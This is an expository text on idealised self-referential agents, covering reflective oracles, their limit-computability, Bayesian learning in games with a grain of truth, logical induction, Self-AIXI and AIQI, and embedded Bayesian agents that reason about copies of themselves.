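The diagonal program makes every forecast of 0 or 1 wrong by outputting the opposite. Letting the predictor state a probability is not enough, because a program could read the forecast "1 with probability 0.5" and then output 1 every time. The contradiction disappears if the predictor answers at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer would make itself wrong.

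### An oracle that may answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in one step, even if no program could answer them. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle for questions about programs that can toss coins and can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

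- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1, meaning "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0, meaning "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every such M and p. Its random answers are independent, so a program that makes the same query twice may get different answers.

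Suppose M queries the oracle about itself at p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. If q is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes q equal to 1.
2. If q is greater than 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes q equal to 0.
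3. If q is 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

The only consistent probability of M outputting 1 is 1/2. M's output still differs from the answer every time, but this isn't a contradiction because the answer is about M's probability of outputting 1, and the rules allow either answer when that probability is exactly 1/2.

The same method works for other programs that ask about themselves at p = 1/2.

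| What the program does | Probability that it outputs 1 | Consistent values of q |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs the answer | q | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Outputs the opposite | 1 − q | 1/2 |
| Asks twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0 | (1 − q)² | About 0.293 |

The last program is an attempt to gain an advantage by querying the oracle again. The oracle's probability of answering 1 falls to about 0.293, but the program still outputs 1 exactly half the time. The third program has three consistent values, so reflective oracles can differ in their answers about it.

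Other programs can use the oracle to estimate M's probability without running M. They query it at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024.

### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to follow the rules for all programs at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other in endless chains. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by considering an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list contains the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and a proposed probability that each program outputs 1. A program partway through its run counts as a separate program.

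We can revise any such list as follows:

1. If a program's number is above p, set the oracle's probability of answering 1 to 1. If it is below p, set it to 0. If it equals p, choose any value from 0 to 1.
2. Work out each program's new number by looking one step ahead. If the program halts with output 1, the number is 1. If it tosses a coin, take the average of the numbers for the two possible next states. If it consults the oracle, take the average weighted by the oracle's probabilities.

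A list that is one of its own allowed revisions describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires that every list has at least one allowed revision, that any average of two allowed revisions of a list is also allowed, and that taking limits of allowed revisions never produces a forbidden one.

The oracle can satisfy these conditions because it may randomise at equality. For the program that does the opposite, the probability of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1. An oracle that could answer only with certainty would have to jump from q = 0 to q = 1 when that probability passed 1/2, skipping q = 1/2, the only consistent value.

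The proof also covers programs that may never halt. If a program runs forever, the oracle can treat it as if it had output 1, 0, or either at random. The oracle's answer therefore doesn't show that the program halts.

### Agents that model each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets a point if the choices match, and player 2 gets a point if they differ. If each player tried to run the other's program before choosing, neither would finish. If both predicted each other perfectly and chose without randomness, one of them could always do better by changing its choice.

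Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a reflective oracle instead. To choose between two actions, a player writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. The player asks the oracle about E at p = 1/2 and follows the answer. E contains a model of the other player, but that player's program only asks the oracle one question, so running it causes no regress.

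Let a and b be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1's program E outputs 1 with probability b, and player 2's does so with probability 1 − a. If b were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and b would be 0, a contradiction. The other cases also lead to contradictions unless a and b are both 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither player tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

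Under the general theorem, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules for the questions they ask. Every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. For example, with the two friends who want to meet at a café, one oracle sends both to the first café and another sends both to the second. The theory therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. It assumes that they share an oracle that has already selected one.

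Accurate prediction doesn't make these players cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, or 1/4 more after we divide the payoffs by 4. If E's first action is defecting, it outputs 1 with probability 0.625, which is above 1/2, so the oracle always recommends defection. The epsilon-grounded FairBot, a computable program that also uses randomness to end a regress, supports cooperation because its move depends on how its opponent responds to it.

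### The oracle can only be approximated

No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities, even to within 1/3. If one could, a diagonal program could use it to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 about the diagonal program at p = 1/2, instead of querying the oracle. It would output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because the diagonal program uses no randomness, the oracle must give one answer with certainty, and an estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to identify that answer. The program then outputs the opposite, which breaks the oracle's rules.

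Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right values, although nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Write a table of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k.
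2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and check whether the results already break the rules.
3. If they don't, add another question and use finer rounding. If no extension of the table works, go back and change an earlier entry.

Each stage has only finitely many tables to try, so the algorithm eventually stops changing any given entry. But an entry that has stayed the same for a billion steps might still change. The search is also enormous, with about 1.3 × 10^30 possible tables for ten questions.

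A reflective oracle is weaker than a device that solves the halting problem. Leike and colleagues show that no program can use reflective oracles to decide halting in general, because a program that did so could also compute the limit of these tables closely enough to carry out the diagonal argument above.

### Learning to predict an equally capable player

So far, the players have known each other's programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn about each other during a repeated game. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponents might use, updates them by Bayes' rule, and responds to maximise its expected payoff. If the players give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than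 ε by changing strategy.

The condition is difficult to meet because a player's best response may be a strategy that its opponent never considered. Suppose that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so the condition holds. But if the players also consider tit for tat, the best response may no longer be one of the strategies they consider.

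Leike and colleagues solve this problem by considering every strategy that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. This class contains both the mixture of strategies that represents a player's beliefs and a best response to that mixture. Computing the best response requires the oracle because two actions may be equally good. A program that calculates their values ever more precisely might never determine that they are equal, and so never choose. The oracle always answers a query at p = 1/2, and if the actions are tied, either answer gives a best response.

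Leike and colleagues then stated that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result applies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, say that it neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies that the result needs. They do both, and show that the players don't need to know that their opponents also use Bayes' rule.

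The result requires the players to know the game. Players who don't know it can keep using a strategy even when a better one is available. In an example by Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails in matching pennies while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but each starts out nearly certain that any change would reduce its payoff to zero forever, so neither tries one.

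Players can avoid this trap by using Thompson sampling, in which they occasionally draw a possible environment at random, according to their current beliefs, and act as if it were the real one. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if all players do this, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. But the players may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

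### Pricing the outputs of slow programs

Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) offers a method that a real computer could in principle run. Their logical inductor, the simulated market mentioned earlier, sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences each day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved sentences.

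The one condition on the prices is that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time may have the chance of unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm meets this condition by simulating more and more traders with limited budgets. Each day it searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, guarantees that such prices exist, because the rules require every order to vary continuously with the prices.

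This condition has several consequences for predicting programs:

- Suppose program n counts to 10^(10^n) and then outputs 1. The price on day n of "program n outputs 1" approaches 1 as n grows, long before any simulation could finish. The same holds for any list of provable sentences that a program can generate quickly.
- Consider the digit of π at position 10^(10^n). If no efficient trader can find a pattern in these digits, the price on day n of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1.
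- Suppose a program quickly generates a list of programs that never halt, even though this may be unprovable. For any computable step limit f(n), the price on day n of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0.

A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. One such sentence, for each day n, is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2." At a price of 0.4, the sentence would be true, and a trader who bought a share would gain 0.6. At a price of 0.6, it would be false, and a trader who sold a share would gain 0.6. If such chances kept recurring, a trader could make unlimited profits, so the price approaches 1/2.

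The sentence is still either true or false on each day, and anyone who calculates the exact price can find out which. Traders can't exploit this because their orders must change gradually with the price, so they can't switch abruptly from buying just below 1/2 to selling at 1/2 or above, or respond to other arbitrarily small differences. This restriction serves the same purpose as the reflective oracle's random answers, but it removes the contradiction only in the limit.

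Over time, a logical inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches its current expectation of that sentence's price on a chosen later day. Conditional on the later price being above 0.9, its current price for the sentence is at least about 0.9. The inductor therefore treats its later prices as better informed, even though it can't yet run the calculations behind them.

All these guarantees about prices hold only in the limit. The theorems don't specify the day on which a price will come within, say, 0.01 of the right value. The market would still meet the condition if we replaced its prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers. The algorithm finishes its calculation each day, unlike an attempt to compute a reflective oracle exactly, but it is far too slow for practical use.

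### An agent that learns what it will do next

Unlike a logical inductor, AIXI, an idealised agent introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, acts as well as predicts. It gives some probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it observes the results of its actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will also act optimally afterwards. This requires an enormous search. With two possible actions at each step, there are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 actions, and the search must also cover what the agent might observe along the way.

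In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed replacing this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, maintains a mixture ξ of possible environments and a mixture ζ of policies that might describe its own behaviour. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), it updates ζ by how accurately each policy predicts its actions. After a history h, it chooses the action a that maximises

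Q(h, a) = the expected reward from taking a now and then acting as ζ predicts, in the environment that ξ predicts.

The agent therefore doesn't have to work out what it should do later, only what it probably will do.

Bad self-predictions can keep the agent from improving. Suppose it can either spend some money now for a reward of 4 or invest the money. If it invests, it will later choose between collecting a reward of 10 and getting nothing. An agent that expects to collect with probability 0.3 values investing at 3, so it spends the money. It would have collected the reward, but it never reaches that choice and so may never correct its prediction.

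Catt and colleagues claimed to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that the proof rests on unjustified assumptions, and they credit Wyeth with noticing the problem. They fix it with random exploration, where the agent picks an action at random with a small probability τ. If τ is 0.02, the agent in the example invests by accident in 1 percent of rounds. After investing, it collects the reward 99 percent of the time. Once its self-prediction reflects this, it values investing at 9.9 and starts to invest deliberately.

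Kim and Lee prove that the exploring agent eventually gets within ε of the best possible expected reward, where ε depends on τ. The proof still requires a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the mixture ζ must include the agent's actual policy, even though that policy depends on ζ. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Because it relies on the oracle, this agent is limit-computable rather than computable.

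Kim and Lee also propose an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It predicts only the total reward it will receive after each action, with later rewards counting for less. In one example, each step's reward counts for 90 percent as much as the previous one's, and the agent should get within 0.1 of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorem then allows it to explore in at most one step in 1,000 and requires it to predict rewards 66 steps ahead. AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because its future rewards depend on its own future choices. It can go wrong if it learns from another agent's history, since it then predicts the rewards the other agent would get.

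### Agents that include themselves in the world they predict

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it can't use its own choice as evidence about what another player will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sets of beliefs. Its "embedded Bayesian agents" assign probabilities to whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and uses both to update its beliefs about which universe it is in.

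This matters when an agent faces a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to its opponent being a copy, and assumes that any other opponent chooses independently. If it treats its own action as evidence about the copy's action, its expected payoff from cooperating is 3s − 1 higher than from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 1/3. A causal reasoner would defect even if s were 1. The framework adopts evidential decision theory, so its cooperative results will not persuade someone who rejects that theory. The agent also needs to assign a probability above zero to each of its present options, which Levi would not allow.

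Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour relates to that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, their counterpart to Nash equilibrium, the policies are best responses given the actual similarities between the agents. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within any ε.

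The subjective version is a weaker result than it may sound, because observation corrects an agent's predictions about what happens but not its beliefs about what would happen if it took an action it never takes. An agent could keep cooperating because it wrongly believes its opponent would match a defection. The agent in the five-and-ten problem had a similar false belief about the bill it never took.

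Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth by starting from a prior that covers all computable universes and favours those with short descriptions. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, so the agent has reason, without any special assumption, to expect others to resemble it.

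Suppose that describing the opponent as "the same program again" takes ten bits. A copy then has a prior probability of about 1 in 1,024, with the other possible programs sharing the rest. This is far below the 1/3 needed for cooperation. If a program other than a copy would match the agent's move half the time, each matching move doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy, and ten in a row raise the probability to about one half. Cooperation can therefore depend on what the agent has observed, even though the prior favours similar programs.

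Neither the prior nor the reflective oracle, which makes the agents' beliefs about each other consistent, can be computed. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a useful model of AI systems built on large neural networks that predict actions and observations together. But the convergence theorem applies to such a system only if its predictions give some weight to the true universe, including the system itself, and training does not guarantee that.
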